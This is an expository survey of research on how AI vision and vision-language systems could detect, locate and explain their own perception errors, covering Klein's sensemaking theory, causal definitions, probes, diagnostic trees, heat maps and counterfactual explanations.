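# AI systems that explain how and why they misread the world

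## What a sense-making error is and what would explain it

AI systems that classify images, drive cars or answer questions about pictures sometimes mistake their input for something else. Explaining such a mistake means saying what caused it, and one line of research asks whether the system could do this itself. In a well-known case, researchers trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It mostly worked, but when the researchers checked which part of a picture led to the answer "wolf", they found it was the snow, because all the wolf photographs had snow and none of the husky photographs did. David Gunning, then a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, retold the case in *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. His point was that anyone who can see what the classifier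 bases its answer on can also see where it is likely to fail. This one would be likely to mistake a husky photographed in snow for a wolf.

A sense-making error is a mistake about what a system's input is or means, such as a wrong label, a missed object, or a misread scene. This is a working definition, since the phrase has no settled technical one. A system makes such an error when its output, or an internal result that later steps depend on, assigns the input a property it lacks. This doesn't imply that the system believes or understands anything. A car that correctly detects a pedestrian but brakes too late has made a different kind of error. An error explanation is an account of what caused a particular mistake or a recurring kind of mistake.

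The word "sensemaking" was in use before it was applied to machines, and people disagree about what it means. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two meanings. The organisation theorist Karl Weick uses the word for how people fit surprising events into frameworks and construct meaning, influenced by their identity and the people around them. In human-computer interaction, it means finding representations that help people search for information and answer questions. A third account, by the psychologist Gary Klein, is the most useful for understanding mistakes.

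### How people misread a situation, and how far machines resemble them

Klein introduced his data/frame theory in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman. A frame is the structure a person brings to events, such as a story, map, script or organisational diagram. *FOCUS*, a 2007 US Army report by Sieck, Klein and colleagues, defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. One or two early cues act as anchors and bring a frame to mind. The frame determines what counts as relevant, what counts as noise and where to look next. New data add detail to the frame or conflict with it. On this view, people select data from what is available and define them in terms of the frame they already have. They may elaborate the frame, question it, preserve it, compare it with others, look for a new one or replace it.

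According to the theory, a person can go wrong in three ways. A lost driver may misread the data, taking one church for another. She may choose the wrong frame because her first two landmarks fit several roads equally well. She may also explain away a river that does not fit her frame, which Sieck and colleagues call "bending the map". These errors lead to one another, so a driver who preserves the wrong frame goes on to misidentify the next landmark.

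One of the report's experiments shows that people can notice a problem correctly and still keep a wrong frame. Participants read about US forces in Kosovo who escorted Serb students to college by bus. The forces cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one, and then to a lightly armed guard on the bus, and the number of riders fell from 60–80 a day to 10. Most participants (73%) recognised the fall as the main problem, but far fewer questioned the assumption that the students decided whether to ride. In the real incident, their mothers were keeping them at home, and only three participants thought of the family. Participants with field experience were three to four times as likely as the others to ask who was deciding, but no more likely to find the right answer.

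In machines, the closest match to a frame is what a model has absorbed in training. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests what happens when this conflicts with a picture. It asks vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to count the legs of animals shown with an extra leg. The test uses 91 well-known animals (23 birds and 68 mammals), each at three resolutions, for 273 images in all. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog has given the usual number for dogs instead of the number in the picture. Klein's scheme raises the question of whether the model failed to register the fifth leg or registered it and still answered from expectation. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. Varying the resolution helps a little, because errors caused by poor visibility should become less common as resolution increases.

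The match is weaker in two respects. Sieck and colleagues describe sensemaking as deliberate, conscious and usually triggered by an anomaly. A classifier that turns an image into a label in a single pass has no step at which it could detect that the data do not fit and look for another frame. Systems that write out intermediate steps or consult a second sensor come closer to doing this. Human frames also make sense to other humans. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* (2021) describes "overinterpretation", in which a model makes confident predictions from details that mean nothing to people and that it does not organise into a story or a map.

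In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein and his co-authors suggest that their theory "might be useful for intelligent systems applications". But according to the reference entry *Schools of sense-making*, Klein also warned against letting the term "sense-making" become an umbrella for any effort to build such systems. It is safest to use the theory as a source of questions about an error: what the system registered, what it expected, and what happened to the evidence that did not fit.

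### What counts as a cause

A factor is a cause of an outcome if changing it, with the rest held fixed, would have changed the outcome. The change has to be an intervention, meaning that someone sets the factor to a new value rather than comparing cases that happen to differ. In the husky collection, snow and wolves always appeared together, so comparing those photographs could not separate their effects. Painting out the snow can separate them because it changes the background and leaves the animal the same.

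In symbols, let the output be Y = F(C, B), where C is the factor in question and B is everything else. In a case where C = c and B = b, the factor C is a cause of the output if

F(c′, b) ≠ F(c, b)

for some alternative value c′. The choice of c′ matters more than it seems to. Replacing snow with grass asks about snow as against grass. Replacing it with a grey rectangle also asks how the classifier reacts to grey rectangles.

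The definition fails when two causes are each sufficient alone. Suppose the classifier outputs "wolf" whenever it detects snow (S) or a wolf-like coat (G), and this husky's photo has both. Removing the snow or changing the coat alone leaves the answer at "wolf", because the other feature is still enough to produce it. By the test above, neither is a cause, which is absurd because the answer changes when both are gone.

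One repair is to test groups of factors and find the smallest group that alters the output when changed. That gives the right verdict here (snow and coat together), but n factors form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, which is already over a million for 20 factors. Another repair is to remove the coat first and then test whether the snow makes a difference. It does, so the snow counts as a cause in a wider sense, but this verdict rests on a picture that nobody took. An engineer who uses neither repair and tests one factor at a time will conclude that nothing in the picture mattered.

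An error also has too many causes to list. When a system labels a husky a wolf, for example, one cause is that the camera worked. The form of the question narrows the list. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, find three ideas in nearly every discipline that studies explanation: explanations are generally causal, they depend on their audience, and they are contrastive, answering "Why P rather than Q?" People also tend to single out the abnormal factor against a background of normal ones. Here P and Q are labels, and a different contrast can call for a different cause. Snow may explain why the system answered "wolf" rather than "husky", but it would hardly explain "wolf" rather than "sheep", where the muzzle and ears probably matter more. For an error, the natural contrast is the correct answer, so an explanation has to account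 for the gap between the score for the wrong label and the score for the right one.

Even with the contrast fixed, a cause may lie in the input, in the computation, in the training or in the design of the system. In the husky case the four might look like this:

| Where the cause lies | Possible cause | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Snow behind this dog | Put grass in place of the snow |
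| Computation | An internal feature that responds to white ground and raises the score for "wolf" | Suppress that feature while the network runs |
| Training | Snow in every wolf photograph and in no husky photograph | Add huskies in snow and train again |
| Design | The classifier receives the whole picture, background included | Crop the picture to the animal first |

All four answers can be true of the same mistake, and which one is useful depends on who is asking. Someone holding the photograph can use the first, while only a developer can act on the third. An answer about the input can also leave out what its reader most needs to know. Kaur and colleagues imagine a doctor who is shown which symptoms counted most towards a predicted diagnosis, but not that the patient belongs to a group for which the model had little training data.

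### Causes, justifications and plausible stories

A justification gives reasons why an output is right or appropriate, while a causal explanation identifies what produced it. Meske and colleagues trace the distinction to William Swartout's 1983 work on expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Swartout argued that a trace of the program's steps could explain its behaviour, but that justifying the behaviour required the knowledge people had used to build the program. The two may coincide when an output is correct, but they cannot when it is wrong, because a wrong answer has causes and no good justification. A system that can only justify its outputs will therefore give reasons why its wrong answer is right.

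Meske and colleagues want more of the other kind of account. In their terms, explainable AI answers "How did the AI decide?", while users need an answer to "Why does this make sense?" The healthcare professionals they studied preferred explanations tied to their own context. Their invented example shows the risk. A hospital system recommends a lower dose of blood-pressure medication, and a standard attribution method divides the recommendation among the inputs: age +0.12, recent blood-pressure readings −0.08, kidney tests +0.15. The friendlier explanation, in words, is that the dose should fall because the readings have been good and kidney function has declined. This omits age. It also treats the blood-pressure readings as a reason for the lower dose, although a minus sign in such scores usually marks a factor that counted against the output. The explanation is medically sound, but it misdescribes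 what the system did.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. "This is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown" would sound right even if the network had relied on the bark of the tree. A true report of overinterpretation ("these few pixels at the edge") would sound like nonsense. Kaur and colleagues, following Weick, propose that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for the accurate one. They derive this from theory and do not test it, but it is a reason not to use readers' approval as a measure of truth.

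### The research aim

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, produced the most explicit statement of what users should be able to learn from an AI system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists six questions from a user's point of view: why the system acted as it did, why it did not choose an alternative, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct a mistake.

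Beside them he listed what the user of a finished system should be able to say, ending with "I know why you erred". The programme's measures did not quite match this aim. They covered users' satisfaction, mental model of the system, task performance and trust. Correctability, which included identifying and correcting errors, came last and was labelled "Extra Credit".

The programme mostly produced knowledge about users. Its teams ran studies with about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised, as DARPA's Matt Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. That last finding is encouraging for error explanation,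 although Turek lists it as a takeaway without an effect size.

One technique from the programme, Guided Zoom from the University of California, Berkeley, did correct errors. It compares the evidence behind a classifier's first answer with the evidence the classifier acquired in training, and revises the answer where they disagree. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images, and by 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft. The gains are modest, and correcting a label does not explain why the first one was wrong.

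In *Accountability Layers*, the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin (2023) asks whether self-explaining architectures could "help anticipate failures instead of providing justifications post hoc". She focuses on machines with many parts, above all self-driving cars, where opaque vision systems have led to injuries and deaths without an explanation of how and why. She proposes that the parts give one another reasons for what they do. An explanation produced while the car is driving might prevent a crash, but the system has to find the weak point without the knowledge of the outcome that an account written afterward can draw on.

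### Six requirements

Taken together, the definitions and the aims set six requirements for a system that explains its own sense-making errors.

1. It must notice the error, usually without having the right answer to hand. Klein and Crandall, writing about people, separate detecting a problem, when something first arouses concern, from identifying it, when one can specify what is wrong. A system may well manage the former and not the latter.
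2. It must locate the error. In a car the fault might lie in a dirty lens, in the detector that missed a cyclist, or in the step that merged camera and radar, and each calls for a different remedy.
3. It must name a cause that makes a difference. If changing the named factor leaves the output as it was, the system has to show that a second sufficient cause was at work or give up the claim.
4. It must say this in terms a person can check. "The snow in the background" passes, since anyone can crop the photograph and run it again. A list of internal numbers passes only for someone with the tools to alter them. DARPA's own reviewers of the psychology of explanation, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, accept persuasion as a goal of explanation but put it after an understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it can make.
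5. It must be true to the process that produced the error, including when that process looks foolish.
6. It must allow correction, of the system and also of the explanation. A person who gives a wrong explanation can amend it or take it back. Gilpin's complaint in 2023 was that machine-generated explanations offered no way to do either.

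## Noticing an error and finding the stage at which it arose

A system that doesn't have the right answer has to identify a possible error from indirect signs, then work out which stage of its processing went wrong. Researchers have had some success with the first step, but the second is harder.

### Signs that an answer is wrong

In small vision-language models, low confidence is a poor sign that an answer is wrong. These models compute a probability for each word they write, and the probabilities barely drop when the answer is wrong. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. They scored each warning sign by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right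 one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Output confidence scored 0.53 to 0.55, and the sharpness of the model's attention, meaning how tightly it concentrates on one region of the picture, scored 0.50.

A model's confidence can fail to reveal its errors. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, ran a compressed version of the model Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 questions about photographs. The model's confidence averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. Erol notes that short answers may inflate the confidence figure, but a monitor set to flag low confidence would still have missed every error.

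Disagreement among a model's answers is a better sign of an error. To measure it, one asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and checks how often the answers match. With ten samples per question, Mann and colleagues got scores of 0.78 to 0.81, but this took ten times as much computing. Two sensors in a car can give conflicting readings in a similar way.

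But a model can also make the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which a text-only model's preferred answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing and were all wrong. A detector based on disagreement scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, because it can't distinguish an error repeated 16 times from a correct answer repeated 16 times. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors and about as many of the repeated ones, so this kind of detector may work less well as models improve. A vision model that counts four legs on every five-legged dog presumably makes the repeated kind of error too.

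A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect errors that barely show in the output. Mann and colleagues' probes scored 0.96 and 0.97 on two of their models and 0.74 on the third, but across four sets of questions they beat output confidence in only 7 of 12 comparisons. Probes also do worse on errors that a model repeats. Tan and colleagues measured 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on varying ones. Adding a probe on a second model that processed the same question and answer helped. Different models rarely repeat the same error. Llama-3.1-70B did so on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

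### Why a suspicion is not an explanation

In one case that Mann and colleagues describe, the model PaliGemma is asked whether a dog is wearing a collar and wrongly answers "No". The probe correctly flags the answer as unreliable, even though the model's attention is tightly focused, which many people would take as a good sign. But the flag doesn't show whether the model failed to register the collar or registered it and lost it later. A layer-by-layer readout suggests the latter, since support for the right answer grows up to layer 10 but the wrong answer wins at layer 14. Showing that layer 14 caused the error would require changing what happens there, for instance by activation patching. Mann and colleagues call their probes correlational, "not truth oracles".

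Sorting suspected errors into types does not necessarily help. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained one classifier to flag likely errors from an image model's output probabilities and another to sort them by severity. Confusing two breeds of dog counts as "human-like", while confusing a cat with a dog, or a malignant skin lesion with a benign one, counts as "non-human". When the system suspects a non-human error, it switches to the most likely label in the other group, for example from a malignant label to a benign one. The flags correlated only weakly with actual errors, from 0.09 to 0.42 across three datasets, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, non-human errors on the skin images fell from 220 to 145.

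The whole reduction came from benign lesions that the model had called malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. Malignant lesions called benign rose slightly, from 67 to 70, so the reduction is less of a safety gain than it looks. The label "non-human" also describes an error's severity but not its source. An error caused by a blurred photograph would get the same label as one caused by a shortage of similar lesions in the training data, though the two call for different remedies.

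### Four questions in order

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, try to find the stage at which an error arose by using questions that require a model to recognise something in a picture and to know a fact about it. One picture shows Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang. Asked what country the complex is in, a model answered "In Beijing". Asked whether this was Mukden Palace, it said no, it was the Forbidden City. The Forbidden City is in Beijing, so the error seems to have begun when the model misidentified the palace. Another picture shows a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe. The model placed it on the east coast of North America but agreed that it was a pale tussock moth, so it had apparently identified the moth despite naming the wrong place.

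Vo and colleagues turn this contrast into a tree of four questions:

1. **Was the entity recognised?** They ask the model a yes/no question containing the true name, then three more containing the names of similar things, such as another mammal in place of a mammal. The model passes if it says yes to the first and no to the other three. A model that always agrees fails, and one that answers at random passes one time in 16.
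2. **If not, was the image too degraded?** The datasets contain mostly clear pictures, so the researchers made the degraded ones. They took pictures that the model recognised and added blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution in four increasing steps. They kept the first version that the model no longer recognised and labelled it a "visual-evidence failure". An undamaged picture that the model fails to recognise is an "unknown entity".
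3. **If the entity was recognised, was the answer right?** A separate language model compares the answer with the reference. A right answer is a "success".
4. **If the answer was wrong, does naming the entity repair it?** "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?", with the picture still in view. If the model now gets it right, the error is an "unrecallable fact". If not, it is an "unknown fact".

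For the palace, checking stops at the first failed check, and the error is classed as an unknown entity. For the moth, checking continues to the fourth question. The order matters because a model can misread something and still give the right answer. If the model had said "China", it would have been right about the country but still wrong about the palace.

A model might also answer correctly without using the picture, so the researchers replaced each picture with a white canvas and dropped the question if any of their models still got it right. They also dropped yes/no questions and those offering a choice with "or". That left 4,863 of 6,300 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 of 4,400 about plants and animals. They put these questions to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

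Gaps in knowledge were more common than failures of perception. Unknown facts made up 51–64% of the outcomes on plants and animals and 37–38% on the other set. Unknown entities made up 6–26% and 9–23%, respectively, and unrecallable facts 13–21% and 14–21%. These shares exclude the artificially degraded pictures. No model succeeded on more than 21% of the plant and animal questions or 35% of the others. The test was hard because the filters had removed questions with guessable answers, so the shares may differ in everyday use.

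### Predicting the stage in advance

These checks require the true name or the reference answer, and a deployed system has neither. Vo and colleagues therefore use the tree to label examples, then train a probe for each of the four questions. The probes use activations taken after the model has processed the picture and the question but before it begins to answer. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100, and measure how well a probe ranks the cases it should detect above the rest. The last column gives the score when the probe is trained on the first set of questions and tested on the plants and animals.

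| Question | Where the best probe reads | Score | Reported chance level | Score on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognised? | End of the image | 86.7 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Image too degraded? | End of the image | 97.0 | 31.4 | 84.9 |
| Answer right? | Last eight positions of the prompt | 62.7 | 29.6 | 51.9 |
| Repaired by naming? | Last eight positions of the prompt | 53.5 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

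The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because every picture in one class has artificial damage and none in the other does. A probe could therefore do well by detecting blur and noise, without detecting whether the damage prevented recognition. Vo and colleagues do not claim that the result would carry over to natural problems, such as an object half out of view or an odd camera angle.

The researchers describe the signal for the fourth question as weak, and their figures support this. But two of the reported chance levels are hard to reconcile with the data. Chance on this measure equals the share of cases that the probe is meant to detect. The researchers kept equal numbers of degraded and unknown-entity pictures, so chance should be near 50, but the reported level is 31.4. Unknown facts clearly outnumber unrecallable ones, so chance for that comparison should be well away from the reported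 49.8. The figures would fit if the two levels were swapped, and the fourth question would then be easier to predict than the paper concludes.

The system combines the results of four probes into one diagnosis by multiplying probabilities along the branches. As an invented example, suppose the probes give a probability of 0.6 that the model recognises the entity in a photograph. If the model does not recognise it, the probability that the image is too degraded is 0.25. If the model does recognise it, the probability that the answer will be right is 0.5. The probability that naming the entity would repair a wrong answer is 0.4.

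| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Unknown entity | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Success | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Unrecallable fact | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Unknown fact | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.18 |

The probabilities of the four failures add up to 0.70, so the system should treat its answer as probably wrong. But the method acts on the single most likely outcome, and here success ties with unknown entity. If the chance of recognition rose from 0.60 to 0.61, success would come out ahead, at 0.305 against 0.293, and the system would leave alone an answer that it calculates is about 70% likely to be wrong. A designer could avoid this by checking the total probability of failure first and then choosing among the failures.

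Splitting the problem up helps. The composed tree averaged 49.2 across the five outcomes, while a single classifier that predicted all five at once averaged 41.2.

Vo and colleagues then used the diagnoses to choose repairs, which GPT-5 carried out. If the failure was in the visual evidence, GPT-5 cleaned up the picture. If the entity was unknown, GPT-5 identified it, and if the fact was unknown, GPT-5 supplied facts. If the fact was unrecallable, the original model named the entity and GPT-5 only wrote that name into the question. The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points across the four models and two datasets. Qwen3-VL, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals.

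Those gains are weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. In most settings, the largest part came from the unknown-fact branch, where a much stronger model supplied facts chosen to suit the question. The gains were also measured against giving no help at all. Giving every question the same facts, whatever the diagnosis, might have worked nearly as well.

### One fault or several

Vo and colleagues say that their labels are not causal ground truth and that an error need not have a single source. One difficulty is that the recognition check supplies the name. A model may agree that a picture shows Mukden Palace when someone suggests it, yet never come up with the name unprompted. If it then answers correctly once the question contains the name, the tree labels the error an unrecallable fact, although the model may never have identified the palace by itself. In such cases, the label does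 not clearly separate failing to see from failing to know.

Erol uses a stricter rule, the "most proximal cause", which labels each error with the one fault whose correction alone would make the answer right. The possible faults are missing a prominent object, recognising the object but getting its colour, number or action wrong, and answering from what is usual in similar scenes. The definition is causal, but nobody corrected the faults to see whether the answers changed. GPT-4o assigned the labels from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. It is hard to see how it could distinguish a model that missed an object from one that relied on what is usual.

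"Unrecallable fact" is the only label in the tree that meets Erol's rule by experiment, because the researchers make the correction and the model then answers correctly. The "unknown entity" label does not meet it, because the tree has no later step in which the researchers ask the model what country Mukden Palace is in. If the model got that wrong too, there would be two faults, and correcting the first would leave the answer wrong, but the label would still be "unknown entity."

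The rule can fail when there are two faults. If either fault alone is enough to spoil the answer, like the snow and the coat in the husky example, correcting just one leaves the answer wrong, so no label fits. If the error needs both faults, correcting either one repairs it, so two labels fit.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) describe this problem in an image captioning system with three parts: a detector that lists words for what is in the picture, a language model that makes sentences from them, and a reranker that picks the best sentence. The system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it, and any of the three parts might have prevented the error. The detector had listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and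 the reranker had chosen that sentence even though it ranked 108th among 500 candidates (*Feature Interactions on Steroids*, 2021).

To find out which repairs would help, Nushi and colleagues had crowd workers correct each part's output for 1,000 images, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Before any corrections, people judged 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the language model to 59.3%, and only the reranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The separate gains total 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so on average the effects of the faults are nearly additive.

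Correcting an error at one stage may not improve the final output in a particular case. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it produced a sentence about a person instead.

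## Finding what in the input caused the error

Once investigators know that a system misread a picture, they can look for the cause by marking the parts of the picture that contributed to the wrong label, or by searching for a change to the picture that would have produced the right one. Marking parts is simpler but explains less.

### Heat maps

A heat map overlays a picture with colours that show how much each pixel contributed to a label. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) reviews many of the standard methods, which date from the 2010s. In the occlusion method, the investigator covers one patch at a time and records how far the label's score falls. LIME makes many altered copies of the picture, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple model to the results. This took several minutes per picture on a large network of the time. Layer-wise relevance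 propagation, which Samek and Müller helped to develop, is much faster. It divides the output score among the units in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels.

A heat map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not why that evidence favoured the label. Samek and Müller point out that it doesn't show whether the highlighted pixels matter separately or only together. It also doesn't connect those pixels to anything a person would name. A bright patch on a husky's head could mean that the classifier used the colour of the fur, the shape of the ears, or the contrast between the head and the snow, and the person looking at the map has to guess which.

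This limit remains even when the map is exact. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, work with a classifier that estimates, for each label, how probable the picture would be if that label were right. It then chooses the label that makes the picture most probable. The classifier divides the picture into small pieces called tokens, so one can compare two labels token by token:

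contribution of a token = log p(token | coarser tokens, wrong label) − log p(token | coarser tokens, right label)

If the classifier uses these probabilities directly, the contributions add up to the gap between the two labels' scores, which is the gap that an explanation of an error has to account for. (The full system also averages over slightly altered copies of the picture, so there the sum is only approximate.)

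Yet some of the errors that Chen and colleagues examined remain unexplained. The most common kind is confusion between similar classes, such as a hen and a cock. The maps can highlight sensible regions for both classes while the label is still wrong. The map then rules out some explanations, such as a distracting background, but doesn't show what about those regions led to the wrong label. In another case, the picture contains a modem and a laptop, the official label is "modem", and the classifier answers "laptop". Knowing where the evidence lay is more useful here, because it suggests that the classifier recognized a real laptop rather than misreading the picture.

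Chen and colleagues also compared their maps with LIME and with SHAP, another method that works from altered copies. They removed the highest-scoring tokens first and tracked how fast the probability of the right label fell, then did the reverse by adding tokens. On the basic version of their classifier, LIME did best on both tests. On a fine-tuned version, their own maps did slightly better, scoring 0.944 against 0.939 for adding tokens (higher is better) and 0.605 against 0.614 for removing them (lower is better). The advantage of their maps is mostly that they take less computation, since they need only two runs of the model, while LIME was given 5,000 altered versions. To "remove" a token, they left its term out of the sum without running the model on a changed picture, which is a weaker test than planting a known fault and checking whether the map highlights it.

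### The smallest change that repairs the label

A counterfactual is a changed version of a case, used to see whether the outcome changes with it. For a misread picture, the useful one is the smallest change that turns the wrong label into the right one. Finding it is a constrained minimisation:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y and x′ ∈ R

Here x is the picture, x′ is the changed picture, d measures the difference between them, f is the classifier, y is the right label and R is the set of realistic pictures. Someone has to supply y, since a deployed system doesn't have the right answer.

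A search for the smallest edit to a picture that changes a classifier's answer often finds one that alters many pixels by amounts too small to see. The result is called an adversarial example. This noise changes the label, so it meets the test for a cause, but it doesn't help anyone understand the mistake. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with its own method, Mirror-CFE, which learned to add invisible noise when it was trained simply to keep the changed picture close to the original.

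Mirror-CFE avoids searching among pixels. The classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, z, just before it decides on a label. In the space of such lists, the boundary between two labels is a flat surface, w·z + b = 0. The method moves the picture's point straight towards that surface and out the other side:

z(k) = z − 2k · (w·z + b)/‖w‖² · w

At k = 0 the point is at its original position. At k = 0.5 it lies on the boundary, where the two labels have equal scores, and at k = 1 it reaches its mirror image, where the scores are swapped. With more than two labels, the method has to adjust the end point numerically. A second network generates an image for each point along the path, so the investigator can watch the image change while the classifier stays the same.

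In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' examples, the classifier misclassifies a handwritten 4 as a 9. The method gradually changes the picture from "9" towards "4". When k is nearly 0.8, the top of the digit bends upwards and confidence in "4" rises sharply. This makes sense to a person because a 9 has a closed loop at the top, while many people write a 4 with an open top. A natural explanation is that the top strokes of this 4 looked too much like a closed loop.

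That explanation still needs checking. The labels should tie at the halfway point, but the bend appears well past it, so a smaller change may have been enough. The second network also redraws the whole digit and may alter other strokes slightly. Redrawing only the top strokes and running the classifier again would show whether they are enough.

In a second example, the classifier labels a checked coat a shirt, and the label changes to "coat" as the method removes the checks. Chowdhury and colleagues note that many shirts in the dataset have checks, and they call the classifier's answer reasonable. The counterfactual supports the claim that the checks caused the error in this picture, but it can't establish the claim about the training data.

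Chowdhury and colleagues compared Mirror-CFE with five earlier methods. The table gives the share of changed pictures that got the intended label, before and after the researchers blurred them. Blurring should destroy invisible noise, so a large drop in this share suggests the method produced adversarial examples.

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% → 74% | 100% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
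| REVISE | 2% → 15% | 19% → 8% | 11% → 37% |
| CEM | 3% → 16% | 10% → 4% | 14% → 44% |
| ExpGAN | 100% → 61% | 99% → 82% | 60% → 50% |
| C3LT | 100% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 99% → 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, first change that works | 100% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |

The blur test misses some adversarial examples. After blurring, 99% of the pictures made by Mirror-CFE's first working change keep their label, yet the researchers judge two of the three clothing examples they show, and their one blood-cell example, to be adversarial. The changes became visible only further along the path, so the smallest change was not the most informative one. The classifiers were also right on 94 to 99% of the pictures, so the comparison presumably consists mostly of changes from a right label to a wrong one, with few repairs of real errors.

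### Searching over named features

A person still has to put a changed picture into words. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, removed that step by searching over named features, so that the answer comes out as "less snow" or "darker fur". They started with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each one they collected about 100 pictures that showed it and 100 that didn't, then trained a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe gives each concept a direction, c, in the network's activations, and moving along it stands for adding more of the concept. The search then looks for the amounts a₁ to aₙ that

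minimise L(y, h(z + a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ)) + α Σ|aᵢ| + β‖a‖

where z is the picture's activations, h is the rest of the network and L is large when the right label, y, gets a low probability. The last two terms penalise large changes and keep most of the amounts near zero, so the explanation stays short. Limits on each amount keep it realistic. The search can't add a concept that is already in the picture, remove one that isn't there, or add more of it than the training pictures ever showed.

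To test the method, Abid and colleagues planted shortcuts in 20 image classifiers. Each classifier learned from 750 pictures to distinguish five kinds of animal, one of which always appeared with the same extra feature, such as dogs in snow. They then took 50 misclassified pictures of that animal without the feature and checked whether the feature was among the top three concepts in the explanation. It was there 95% of the time on average, compared with 73% for an earlier method, CoCoX, and 2% for concepts picked at random. When they ran their method on a classifier without the planted shortcut, the feature came up only 4% of the time, so the method was responding to the shortcut and not just to the pictures.

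In the dog example, adding snow corrects the error. The classifier made its mistake because snow was missing, unlike the wolf-and-husky classifier, which was misled by snow in the picture. A heat map would struggle to show that missing snow caused the error, since there are no snow pixels to highlight.

The test favoured the method in one respect, because the planted feature was always on the list of concepts. When Abid and colleagues removed it, the method named related concepts or ones that often appear alongside it. These may be useful hints, but a reader who didn't know the right concept was missing could mistake them for the cause. The method also changes activations rather than the image itself, so someone still has to make a picture of the dog in snow to confirm the result.

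### Shortcuts and meaningless fragments

The snow is a shortcut feature, which means it goes with the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label correct. Real datasets contain shortcut features too. Samek and Müller describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised boats by the water, trains by the rails and horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the horse pictures carried the watermark, and for years neither the competition's organisers nor its entrants noticed. Such a classifier does well on test pictures from the same source but fails on a picture of a boat on a trailer.

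In overinterpretation, a classifier relies on evidence that means nothing to people even when someone points it out, unlike a watermark, which they can understand. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* by repeatedly masking the pixels whose loss least reduced a classifier's confidence, until only a small fragment remained. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one classifier was right on 95.2% of whole pictures and 94.8% of pictures with only 5% of their pixels left. Four people labelling such fragments got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at whole pictures. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the fragments often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the shape of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

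These fragments were smaller in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones. This is surprising because the classifiers were less confident about the pictures they got wrong, so they should have needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. Carter and colleagues take the smaller size as a sign that relying on such fragments leads to mistakes.

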